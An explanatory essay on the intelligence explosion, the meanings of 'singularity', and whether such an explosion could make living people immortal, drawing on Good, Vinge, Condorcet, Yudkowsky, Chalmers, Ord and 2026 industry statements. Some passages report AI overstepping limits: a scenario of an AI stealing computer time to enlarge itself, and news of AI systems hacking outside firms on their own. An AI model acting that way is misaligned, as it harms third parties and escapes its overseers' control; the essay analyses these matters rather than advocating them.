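# The intelligence explosion, the singularity and the prospect of immortality for people now alive

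## What an intelligence explosion is, and what immortality would mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and each improvement makes further improvements easier or faster. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement. The process is supposed to lead to superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual field. Many people call the same event "the singularity", though that term is less precise and some writers have stopped using it.

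Some people who expect an intelligence explosion also expect it to make people immortal, including people alive today. This second claim needs its own support, because an intelligence explosion could leave human lifespans unchanged or shorten them. Medicine could also overcome ageing without one.

### Good's argument

The classic statement of the idea comes from Irving John Good, a British statistician who worked with Alan Turing on German codes during the Second World War. Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The argument for an explosion takes up only a few lines, which the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reprints, with an account of Good's life, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*. The steps of the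 argument are as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

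Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

The third step applies the definition to a particular case and is hard to fault. The fourth is less secure. If people build the best ultraintelligent machine they can, that machine, being a better designer than people, could presumably build a better one. An explosion needs many such rounds of improvement, so each new machine must be able to build a better one in turn, and the gains must not dwindle away.

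Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expressed that missing premise as a number in a *Scientific American* interview with John Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. The number is k, where an improvement of size δ makes an AI clever enough to find a further improvement of size kδ. If k stays above 1 for long enough, the gains cascade. If k stays at some fixed value below 1, each gain is smaller than the last and the total never exceeds δ/(1 − k). With k at one half, for example, all the later improvements together add only as much as the first. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine does not determine k.

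Good also assumed that somebody would want to build an ultraintelligent machine. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had remarked that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good, in a passage quoted by Barrat, agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that for double the cost it could be ultraintelligent. His answer to Bowden depends on this guess about how ability scales with spending.

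Later writers define the start and end of the process differently. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) describe a chain of events that begins with human-level AI and leads, fairly rapidly, to systems whose capabilities far surpass those of "biological humanity as a whole". Good's process starts with a machine already superior to any single person. The difference matters because a machine that outdoes the best living physicist may still be less capable than the physics profession as a whole.

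Good's remark about the last invention holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that Barrat complains people tend to leave out when they quote the passage. People would have to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, and so would have to trust its answer before they could check it. In current terms, Good was assuming the machine was already aligned, meaning that it reliably pursued what its makers or humanity intended, at least enough to give honest advice about itself.

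Good (1959) had already written, in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, that an "explosion" would follow once a machine could design a better one, and that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. Barrat reads his 1965 claim about survival as a response to the nuclear arms race, war and pollution, problems that seemed to call for better thinking than people could supply. By 1998 Good had changed his mind. In an autobiographical note he suspected that "survival" in that claim should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over.

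Long life has only a small place in Good's account of intelligent machines, though others made much more of it. In a 1962 book chapter, Good listed over-population, "owing to the elimination of disease", among the problems that the machines would cause and then have to solve.

### From von Neumann to Vinge, and back to Condorcet

The word "singularity" has a separate origin. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam wrote a memoir of his late friend John von Neumann, a founder of modern computing. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and faster. This seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by growing without bound. Here the word is a metaphor for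 a similar break in human history. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without giving a date or mentioning thinking machines.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, linked the word "singularity" to superhuman intelligence. In his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists an opinion piece published in *Omni* in January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". Prasad (2019), in *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, mentions two others who worked on similar ideas in the 1980s. In 1985 R. J. Solomonoff described six milestones that he believed would lead to AI approaching infinite intelligence in a finite time. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec argued from the steady improvement of computer hardware that robots would reason better than people in roughly fifty years.

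Vinge (1993) spread the term with *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium a decade after the *Omni* piece. He gave four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: computers that are awake and superhumanly intelligent, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the human brain. Whichever came first, the greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligences "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge called this a singularity because it is a point where "our models must be discarded". He thought von Neumann had still been thinking of normal progress, whereas he himself saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. He also did not expect a machine of the sort Good described to be docile,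 and wrote that it would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Good thought it "more probable than not" that people would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but they did not. Vinge predicted in his abstract that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist "within thirty years", or by 2023. In the body of the essay he was more careful, saying he would be surprised if the event occurred before 2005 or after 2030. He added the range because a friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years. Moravec's fifty years end in about 2038.

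Prasad argues that the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet had the hypothesis before any of these people, in the eighteenth century. The case starts from Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. Suppose that each member of a group judges independently whether a statement is true, and that each is right with a probability p above one half. The majority is then more reliable than a single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. With p at 0.6, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. Condorcet saw a virtuous circle in which better collective judgement leads to better teaching, which raises p, and better medicine, which raises the number of people. Both then improve collective judgement further.

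In the *Sketch for a Historical Picture of the Progress of the Human Mind*, which he wrote while hiding from arrest during the Terror, Condorcet also predicted that medicine would become more effective as reason progressed and that average human life would "forever increase". He thus linked runaway knowledge with very long life some two centuries before the *Omni* article.

Whether Condorcet described an intelligence explosion depends on how broadly one defines the term. Prasad defines it broadly, as the possibility that accelerating knowledge and technology will radically change humanity. Condorcet did not describe one in the narrower sense, in which AI improves AI, because his feedback loop runs through citizens and schools. His mathematics also differs in that improvement levels off, since the probability of being right can approach 1 but never exceed it. He does seem to have been the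 first to propose the feedback loop, together with the hope that it would let people live much longer.

### Four things that people call immortality

The most modest prospect is a longer healthy life. People would age more slowly or fall ill later, and might live to 100 or 120 in good health, but they would still eventually die of ageing.

Most writers on this subject use "immortality" to mean an indefinite lifespan, in which people don't die of ageing but can still die from accidents, violence and some diseases. This could come gradually. Some advocates hope for "longevity escape velocity", where medicine adds at least a year to remaining life expectancy for every year that passes.

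How long such a life would last depends on the mortality hazard, the chance that someone alive at the start of a year dies during it. In people today, this hazard climbs steeply with age. Suppose that it stopped climbing and stayed at some constant h, and let L be the number of further years a person can expect, counting the year of death as a whole one. The person gets the coming year and then, with probability 1 − h, is in the same position as before. So L = 1 + (1 − h)L, which gives L = 1/h.

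Healthy people in their early twenties have a roughly 0.07% chance of dying each year. If that risk never rose, their life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. The chance of surviving t years would be (1 − h)^t, where h is the annual risk, and it would fall to one half at about 990 years. The average is higher than this median because a minority would live for a very long time, with one person in ten passing 3,300 years. About 7% would die within the first century. The philosopher Nick Bostrom relies on a lifespan of this order in his 2026 model of whether the risk of building superintelligence is worth taking.

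The figure of 1,400 years is an illustration, and it depends heavily on which risks h includes. Safer cars and better emergency medicine would lower h, and halving it would double the life expectancy. Including rare disasters, such as wars and pandemics, would raise it. A person in their twenties today can mostly ignore a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of dying in such a disaster, because ageing will probably kill them first. Without ageing, disasters would make up a much larger share of the remaining risk. Adding that one-in-a-thousand chance to the 0.07% cuts the life expectancy from 1,400 years to about 590.

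Another proposal is digital survival, in which a computer runs a detailed model of a particular person's brain. Researchers call this whole brain emulation, and others call it mind uploading. If the running model is the person, which many philosophers deny, then the person can keep backups. Suppose there are three copies in three places, each with an independent 1% chance of destruction in any year, and someone replaces lost copies before the next year begins. The chance of losing all three in the same year is one in a million, so the expected survival is a million years. But extra copies don't protect against an event that destroys all of them at once, such as the collapse of the society that maintains them. If such an event also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, the expected survival falls to about a thousand years, which is less than the flesh-and-blood figure above.

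Literal immortality, a life that never ends, is much more demanding than any of these. Any constant hazard above zero, however small, rules it out, because the chance of surviving t years goes to zero as t grows. The hazard would have to keep falling, fast enough that the yearly risks add up to a finite sum over all future time. That is mathematically possible. If the hazard began at 0.07% a year and halved every century, the chance of never dying would be about 87%.

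When Horgan asked Yudkowsky whether he had a shot at immortality, Yudkowsky replied that "literal immortality seems hard", for reasons of physics. Living much longer than a few trillion years would require us to be wrong about the expected fate of the expanding universe. Living longer than about a googolplex years would require us to be wrong about the basic character of physical law. (A googol is 10¹⁰⁰, and a googolplex is 10 raised to the power of a googol.) A mind that runs on a finite machine also has a finite number of possible states, and once it has been through them all it can only repeat them. A machine with N two-way switches has 2 to the power N states, so it needs more than a googol switches to pass through a googolplex of different states. That many switches will not fit inside a Hubble volume, roughly the part of the universe that we can observe. The mind would therefore run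 out of new states before it reached a googolplex, which, as Yudkowsky pointed out, is itself hardly infinity.

Vinge had raised a similar worry on a far shorter timescale. He thought a mind of fixed capacity would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. To go on living it would have to grow, and he wondered what fellow-feeling the enlarged mind could have with the one it started as. He gave no calculation for the few thousand years, and counting brain states does not support the figure, since a human brain has vastly more possible states than it could pass through in that time. The worry makes more sense as a psychological one, about boredom and change. If he is right, it applies even to the longer-lived members of the population with a 1,400-year life expectancy.

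### What the claim about living people needs

When people say that an intelligence explosion could make those now alive immortal, they nearly always mean an indefinite lifespan or digital survival. Either outcome would require four things: an intelligence explosion happens, it goes well, humans or machines then solve ageing or find another way to avoid death, and the person in question is still alive at that point and has access to the result.

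The second condition is easy to overlook because the word "superintelligence" suggests something that solves problems. Good included a proviso that the machine be docile. Muehlhauser and Salamon distinguish a controlled explosion from an uncontrolled one and recommend ways to make the first more likely relative to the second. Vinge wrote that immortality "would be achievable", but in a passage that begins by supposing we could tailor the singularity and attain our most extravagant hopes. In the same essay, he gives the physical extinction of the human race as one possible outcome.

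In the interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky stated the rule that governs a chain like this one: the probability that two things both happen is never greater than the probability of either alone. People often feel the opposite, because each added detail makes a story more vivid. Write E for the explosion, W for its going well, S for a solution to ageing or death, and A for a given person being alive with access to it. The chance of all four is

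P(E) × P(W given E) × P(S given E and W) × P(A given E, W and S).

Putting each factor at 80% gives 41% for the whole, and putting each at 50% gives about 6%. The factors need not be equal, and the later ones are conditional on the earlier ones. Someone could doubt that ordinary research will cure ageing and still think a cure likely once a well-behaved superintelligence exists. The last factor also varies from person to person, since a child can wait many more years than a grandparent can.

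The product covers only the route through an intelligence explosion. If medicine overcame ageing without one, that would add to a living person's chances. The final condition would still apply, because the person would have to be alive when the treatment arrived and be able to get it.

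## Why some writers say "intelligence explosion" instead of "singularity"

"The singularity" can mean that technology will keep speeding up, that AI will start to improve itself, that nobody can foresee what comes next, or that people will merge with machines and stop dying. Writers who say "intelligence explosion" instead want to discuss AI's self-improvement without having to defend the other ideas.

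### Yudkowsky's three schools

In a short essay, Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the people who talked about the singularity into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder "strong claim".

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, starts from the observation that advances in technology speed up further advances. Its core claim is that people expect too little change because they expect about as much as they have seen in their own lives. In the strong version, progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, and a forecaster can predict fairly precisely when a given technology, including AI, will arrive.

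The event-horizon school takes its name from the boundary of a black hole, which no light from inside can cross. Yudkowsky named Vinge as its advocate. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all technological progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything we know. Its strong claim is that the future beyond that point is "absolutely unpredictable", because only a superhuman mind could predict what a superhuman mind would do. Similarly, you would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to predict its next move.

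Yudkowsky placed himself and Good in the intelligence-explosion school. Minds produce technology, so a technology that produces better minds creates a feedback loop. In the strong version of the argument, improvements multiply because each one leads on average to more than one further improvement of similar size (his k is above 1). Progress then happens at the speed of transistors instead of neurons, though not necessarily along a smooth curve, and produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits.

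The core claims support one another. Technology that feeds on itself might produce a mind better than ours, that mind might design another, and the result would probably be very strange. But the strong claims "tend to contradict each other", Yudkowsky wrote. His example was a forecast for 2099 made by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI.

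Some invented numbers show the conflict. Suppose that such an AI arrives in 2039, and that computers have been doubling in speed every two years. If the trend continues, they will double thirty more times by 2099, making them about a billion times faster. But human engineers are the ones who need two years for each doubling. If AI systems take over the design work and run on the chips they design, the next doubling takes two years, the one after it takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so all thirty take just under four years. Computers then reach the speed forecast for 2099 in 2043. If the strong event-horizon claim is true, neither calculation is of much use, because nobody can say what the minds of 2043 will want to build.

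In this example, accelerating change conflicts with each of the other schools. The event-horizon and intelligence-explosion schools also conflict with each other, though Yudkowsky did not spell this out. If nobody can predict anything about a world with superhuman minds, nobody can predict that those minds will keep improving themselves until they reach physical limits.

The strong event-horizon claim looks like the weakest of the three. A spectator who can't foresee Deep Blue's moves can still bet that it will win. But that bet depends on knowing Deep Blue's goal, and people may not know a superintelligence's goal. Anyone who accepts the claim in full also has to give up promising immortality, since that promise is a prediction about what superhuman minds will do.

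Yudkowsky found it annoying when people mashed the schools together into "Singularity paste". He also thought a definition alone was not a school of thought. For example, an old FAQ from the Extropians, a group of technological optimists, defined the singularity as the time when technology develops fastest, just before it begins to slow. He asked what was supposed to follow from that definition.

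### What the narrower term leaves out

By the time of his interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky had stopped using "singularity". He called it a "suitcase word" with "too many mutually incompatible meanings and details packed into it". Such confusion had spoiled an earlier conversation between the two men, in 2008, when Horgan assumed that Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

Horgan also asked Yudkowsky's wife, Brienne, whether she believed in the singularity. She replied that she was confident of an intelligence explosion, if nothing really weird happened first, but "less sure of the other items in the 'singularity' suitcase". She compared the question to being asked whether she believed in robotic trucking. She was equally confident that driverless trucks would replace human drivers, but she would hesitate to say she believed in them if there were a loaded word, "robotruckism", for a package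 of technical claims and economic and sociological ideas.

One of those items is a merger of people with machines. Kurzweil expects human-level machine intelligence by about 2029 and the merger by about 2045, as the journalist Harsh Shivam notes in *AI singularity explained*. Yudkowsky told Horgan that the first superhuman minds were unlikely to come from merging. He compared it to strengthening a horse with a robotic exoskeleton. Engineers could not attempt that until about a hundred years after they had built cars, and the horse would still lose a race to a car.

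Yudkowsky's own 2007 definition, however, does allow for people merging with machines as a route to an explosion. His example of a closed loop was people with brain-computer interfaces using their improved minds to design better interfaces. The wiki of the forum LessWrong still lists augmented or genetically altered humans as a possible way to start an explosion. The term "intelligence explosion" drops only the assumption that people will take part, since machines could keep improving machines without changing human minds or bodies.

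The word "singularity" is also associated with fixed dates. Yudkowsky objected that AI is a software problem, and that nobody can use Moore's law to predict when it will be solved. The only threshold he cared about was the point at which AI software becomes capable of strong self-improvement, and he told Horgan that "we have no graph of progress toward this threshold". So nobody could know whether it was near or far.

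In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) points out that Yudkowsky had earlier predicted a singularity by 2021, in a 1996 article that relied on hardware trends and is now labeled "obsolete". Yudkowsky's later work, Chalmers adds, does not endorse the estimate. Leaving out the date is more honest if nobody knows it, but it also makes the forecast harder to refute than Kurzweil's prediction for 2029, which anyone can check that year.

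The narrower term also leaves out immortality, since neither Good's argument nor Yudkowsky's two claims concern how long people live. Yudkowsky told Horgan that outcomes are "not good by default" and that it is false to tell people they are on course for wonderful times. When Horgan asked if he had a shot at becoming a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky asked why he was adding the cyborg part. An intelligence explosion is the first factor in the chain of four probabilities that immortality depends on. Someone who uses "singularity" to include merger and endless life has already assumed the other three.

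Nick Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" for similar reasons. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he wrote that people had used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these meanings and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he could do without the word. An author can clear up the confusion with a definition, but the connotations are harder to remove, because readers who associate the word with paradise will continue to do so however the author defines it.

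Bostrom also wanted to keep his case separate from growth curves. He cited estimates by the economist Robin Hanson that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years in the hunter-gatherer era, every 909 years in the farming era and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another change of similar size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. Some people take the pattern as a sign that such a change is coming, but Bostrom put little weight on it and thought there were stronger reasons to take machine superintelligence seriously.

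A year earlier, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) had warned that an intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis" as a general economic or technological speed-up, which people by then often called a singularity. He illustrated the difference with a model that Hanson published in 1998, in which computers can run emulations of scanned human brains, so anyone with enough computers can turn them into skilled workers. Hanson concluded that the world economy would double in months. But he did not model a mind smarter than any existing person, or ask whether such a mind could invent a smarter one. An economy could therefore grow at this rate without an intelligence explosion.

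The reverse is possible too. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on existing computers, becoming far more intelligent before anybody has built a new chip factory. Economic statistics might show very little at that stage.

### The renaming of the Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky's organisation, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI told its supporters that the new name was meant "to avoid brand confusion" with Singularity University, an educational organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. The university had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012, and the institute agreed at the same time to change its name. Many people assume that the staff had come to find the word "singularity" confused or embarrassing, but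 MIRI told supporters that both they and the staff naturally had positive associations with the old name.

The popular version has some basis. In the institute's market research, researchers said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan", and the institute thought that "MIRI" suited its shift towards technical research. But these were reasons for choosing a bland new name, and they don't show that the institute would have dropped the old one without the sale of the Summit.

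### The case for keeping the older word

Vinge used "singularity" to make a claim about the limits of prediction, and a writer who says only "intelligence explosion" does not make that claim. He thought science-fiction writers had felt the limit first, because they try to write specific stories about what technology may do. More and more of them, he wrote, felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations led to something unknowable in the near future.

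Vinge also gave an argument for the wall. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind much like ours that runs faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years of a dog's life. He thought most speculation about superintelligence concerned minds that were merely fast. If he was right, people who picture a superintelligence as a tireless human scientist who does a century of medical research in a year may be wrong about its abilities and about what it would choose to work on.

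Vinge's position was milder than the strong claim that Yudkowsky associated with him. Vinge made predictions about the singularity, for example that it would probably come faster than any technical revolution so far. His essay, which popularized the word "singularity", also combined the core claims of all three schools. It began with the acceleration of technology, described a point where our models fail, and at one stage called "the intellectual runaway" the essence of the singularity. Readers who mix up the three claims are therefore to some extent following Vinge.

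Chalmers kept the word "singularity" but used it only for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not anything becomes infinite. He called this the "core sense" and placed it between a loose sense, in which ever faster technological change has unpredictable consequences, and a very strict one, in which speed and intelligence go to infinity. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, also titled *The Singularity*, he treated the terms as equivalent and wrote of "a singularity (or an intelligence explosion)".

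Chalmers also defended the word on mathematical grounds. Suppose each machine takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. The successor needs only one calendar year for the same work, and the next machine needs six months. If this continued forever, infinitely many generations would fit into four years, and the process "would truly deserve the name 'singularity'". This is presumably physically impossible, but he thought the real process might come close enough to make the name reasonable.

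His papers show that a careful writer can use "singularity" without confusion, but readers can be confused when they see the conclusion without the definition. According to AISafety.info, a site that publishes introductions to AI alignment, the word has a history of being used inconsistently and is "no longer in much use" among alignment researchers.

### What counts as an explosion

"Intelligence explosion" is also ambiguous. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), reserves the term for the case in which "AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time". It uses "self-sustaining acceleration" for a less extreme case, in which AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labour, computing power or other outside inputs. On these definitions, AI could improve itself from today's level to far beyond any human's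 and then level off without causing an intelligence explosion. Muehlhauser and Salamon would count this as one, because their definition requires "merely that a program self-improve to vastly outperform humans".

Writers also disagree about how fast an intelligence explosion has to be. When k is only slightly above 1, Yudkowsky speaks of an "intelligence combustion", in which AI raises economic growth gradually and people have some chance to react. He keeps "explosion" for much larger returns. Others use the term for slower processes. According to AISafety.info, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is "very likely" but expects a "slow takeoff", a continuous rise that eventually becomes very fast. At least the early years of that rise might count as combustion in Yudkowsky's terms.

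*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads to it, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process. Actual usage is less tidy. Vinge allowed for a singularity that came from biological improvement of the human brain. Cunningham and colleagues point out that people also use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which would cover almost every technology in history, while Favaro and Clark (2026) require a technology that has fully automated its own improvement.

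The word "intelligence" also raises a difficulty. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, professors at the University of Sydney quoted in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, deny that there is a "single ladder that humans and machines are climbing". They observe that AI far exceeds people at some tasks and is hopeless at others that any child can do. Chalmers had conceded that his argument, as he first states it, assumes that intelligence exists and can be compared between systems.

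Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid this problem by separating narrow capabilities, such as skill at AI research benchmarks, from broad ones useful across the economy. The narrow capabilities might accelerate alone, with AI systems rapidly getting better at improving AI systems but not much better at anything else. For someone who hopes to live longer, this ambiguity probably matters most, because an explosion confined to AI research would do little for medicine.

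### The return of "singularity" in 2025 and 2026

The heads of AI companies brought the older word back into the news. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) said that people were using AI to do AI research faster. He called this a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code with complete autonomy. Fortune (2025) took him to be making the stronger claim that AI had begun to improve itself.

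Much of the rest of Altman's essay belongs to the accelerating-change school. He forecast systems with novel insights for 2026 and suggested that robots might do real-world tasks in 2027. He described progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical to people facing forwards and flat to people looking back. Such forecasts would be unjustified if we had already passed Vinge's horizon, beyond which the future can't be predicted. Altman also wrote that "the merge happens slowly", so he kept at least one more of the ideas associated with the word "singularity", though he did not promise immortality.

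Altman may have had a different property of black holes in mind from Vinge, whose comparison depends on the fact that nobody can see past the event horizon. In remarks to *Business Insider* that The Week quotes, Bostrom compared the singularity to falling into a black hole. The traveller glides over the event horizon and can never return, yet everything seems the same as before. Bostrom's point, and apparently Altman's, is that people can pass the point of no return without noticing.

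Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, ended the presentation at Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying "We're at the foothills of the singularity". A few hours later he told Albergotti (2026), in *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about 'singularity'*, that they had debated the line "back and forth". In *DeepMind CEO* (2026), Axios connected the remark with his view that artificial general intelligence, or AGI, could arrive within four years. AGI usually means AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual work.

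Hassabis used the foothills image again at an event in June, when he said that people would look back in ten years and recognise where they had been standing. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) reports that he also expected AGI to have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, at ten times the speed. He seems to use "singularity" to mean a transformation of society that starts with AGI, and he was placing it in the future, since foothills come before the mountain.

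Elon Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on X on 22 July 2026, in a message that Shivam reproduces. On 31 July he suggested that he meant AI had already surpassed people in many respects, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *马斯克和奥尔特曼达成共识* (2026). He pointed to AI systems that had hacked outside computers and solved open mathematical problems, as Live Science reports in *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. Deep Blue was superhuman at chess but did not design its successor, so superhuman performance at particular tasks is a weak reason for claiming a singularity in any of the three senses.

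Altman went further than he had in 2025 when he said on the *Relentless* podcast, on 25 July, that "we are now, like, in the singularity". ABC News noted in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) that he said this only days after his company's AI had hacked another firm on its own. On the same podcast, 凤凰网 reports, he estimated that AI could already automate about 30% to 40% of the work people now do, and called this the largest economic change since the Industrial Revolution. If he meant this change by "singularity", he was describing the general economic speed-up that Yudkowsky had distinguished from an intelligence explosion. The Week, however, took him to mean that people can no longer keep up with AI's improvement of itself.

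Journalists who tried to clarify the term "singularity" disagree about where the idea came from and who endorses it. Shivam traces it to Good in 1965, Live Science to von Neumann in the 1950s, and 凤凰网 to Kurzweil in 2005. Shivam also counts Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, among four leaders who made declarations about the singularity, but cites him saying only that AGI had effectively arrived. The Week lists Huang among the sceptics, because he had since dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up".

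In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, complained that, as far as he knew, "none of them has actually defined what they mean". He tried several definitions himself and thought the claim that we have reached the singularity failed under each. People have not merged with AI through brain implants, and no machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual task. He also denied that technology had escaped human control, since people could still shut the systems off if they wanted to. This last point is weaker, because he added that greed is the main reason they don't, and being able to shut the systems off gives people limited control if nobody will do it.

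Researchers can at least compare the narrower claim, that AI progress now sustains its own acceleration, with measurements. Cunningham and colleagues tried this in September 2026. They roughly estimated that the feedback was not yet strong enough to sustain acceleration, though it appeared to be strengthening.

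## Whether AI progress would run away

AI systems already help to improve AI. They write code for their successors, and they have found faster ways to multiply matrices, an operation that neural networks perform constantly. Whether this help will make progress run away is disputed, and depends on Yudkowsky's feedback factor, k, the size of each improvement relative to the one before it.

### How the gains add up

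Suppose the first gain is 1, in any unit of capability. With k at 0.8, the next gain is 0.8 and the one after that is 0.64. The total approaches 5 but never passes it. With k at 1.1, the gains are 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, and they total about 16 after ten rounds and more than 1,100 after fifty.

The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After three rounds the totals are 2.4 and 3.3, and a rough measure of capability might not show the difference.

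There is also no reason why k should stay the same. If it starts at 1.1 and falls by 0.02 every round, the gains grow for six rounds, then shrink, and add up to about 19 times the first gain. The burst of self-improvement would be real but limited. So even if we reliably found that k is above 1 today, we still wouldn't know how far the process would go.

### How fast the gains would come

The feedback factor leaves out time. Economists often model the timing with the equation

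dA/dt = cA^p

where A is the capability of AI systems, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent p expresses how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. Suppose that A starts at 1 and at first grows at a rate of 10% a year. If p is 0.5, A reaches 36 after a century. If p is 1, growth is exponential, with a doubling about every seven years, and A reaches 22,000 after a century. If p is 2, A doubles in five years, passes 100 shortly before the end of the tenth year, and becomes infinite at ten years exactly. Any p above 1 gives an infinite value at some finite date, though with p at 1.1 the date is a hundred years away.

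Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, is not sure that anyone in the field believes A would really become infinite. The equation is meant to describe part of the process, until some factor it omits becomes dominant. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve, as fast growth in a finite world usually does, and to slow well before the infinite point. They add that nobody knows at what point automated AI research, which has only just begun, would slow.

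The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but in practice a company has to build a better system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time, and shows that it matters more than the size of the gains. If every round takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit into a given period. If each also adds a finite amount, the total is finite, however large the additions are. Infinite growth in finite time therefore requires the generation time to shrink towards zero quickly enough for infinitely many rounds to fit into that time.

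Suppose the first loop takes 12 months and each later one takes 0.7 times as long as the one before. The loops last 12 months, 8.4 months, 5.9 months and so on, and the infinite series adds up to 12/(1 − 0.7), or 40 months. The eleventh loop would take about ten days and the twenty-first about seven hours. Suppose instead that the nth loop takes 12/n months, so the loops last 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on. These also shrink towards zero, but too slowly for the total to be finite. Ten loops take 35 months and a hundred take 62, and there is no date by which infinitely many loops have finished.

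Fast loops alone are not enough for AI progress to run away. If k is 0.8, the gains total only 5, even if infinitely many loops fit into 40 months. If k is 1.1 and every loop takes a year, the gains never stop, but growth is only exponential.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that the time each loop of self-improvement takes could get arbitrarily close to zero. Redesigning the software tools around a model can take seconds, training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so their gains would soon run out if the rest stayed the same.

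A minimum loop time rules out infinite growth but still allows very fast growth. If no loop in the 40-month example can take less than a month, and each one raises capability by half, progress begins at 50% a year and the loops reach the minimum after about three years. From then on, capability grows by half every month, or about 130-fold a year. Ord expects a broadly similar path, in which growth speeds up as machines replace people, continues at a fast exponential rate, and finally levels off. He also points out that a tenfold speed-up, even with no change in the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of ordinary progress into each year.

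### The case for an explosion

Chalmers's 2010 argument has two parts. The first is that human-level AI would soon lead to AI more intelligent than any person. This depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Having children is not extendible, because parents who get better at it do not have more intelligent children. Machine learning probably is, because people can change the training process, the data or the size of the model. If an extendible method produced human-level AI, extending that method should take AI past the human level.

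The second part takes up Good's point that such an AI could design a better one. For this to lead to an explosion, the gains must not shrink, so Chalmers assumes that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In other words, k, measured in percentages, does not fall below 1. If a 10% gain leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines' intelligence levels off at about 21% above where it started.

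Chalmers supports the assumption by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Their design abilities differed little on any absolute scale, but Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person would have invented nothing important. The example is suggestive, but it covers only a narrow range of human ability. It may also depend on timing, because Turing's field was new and much remained to be discovered.

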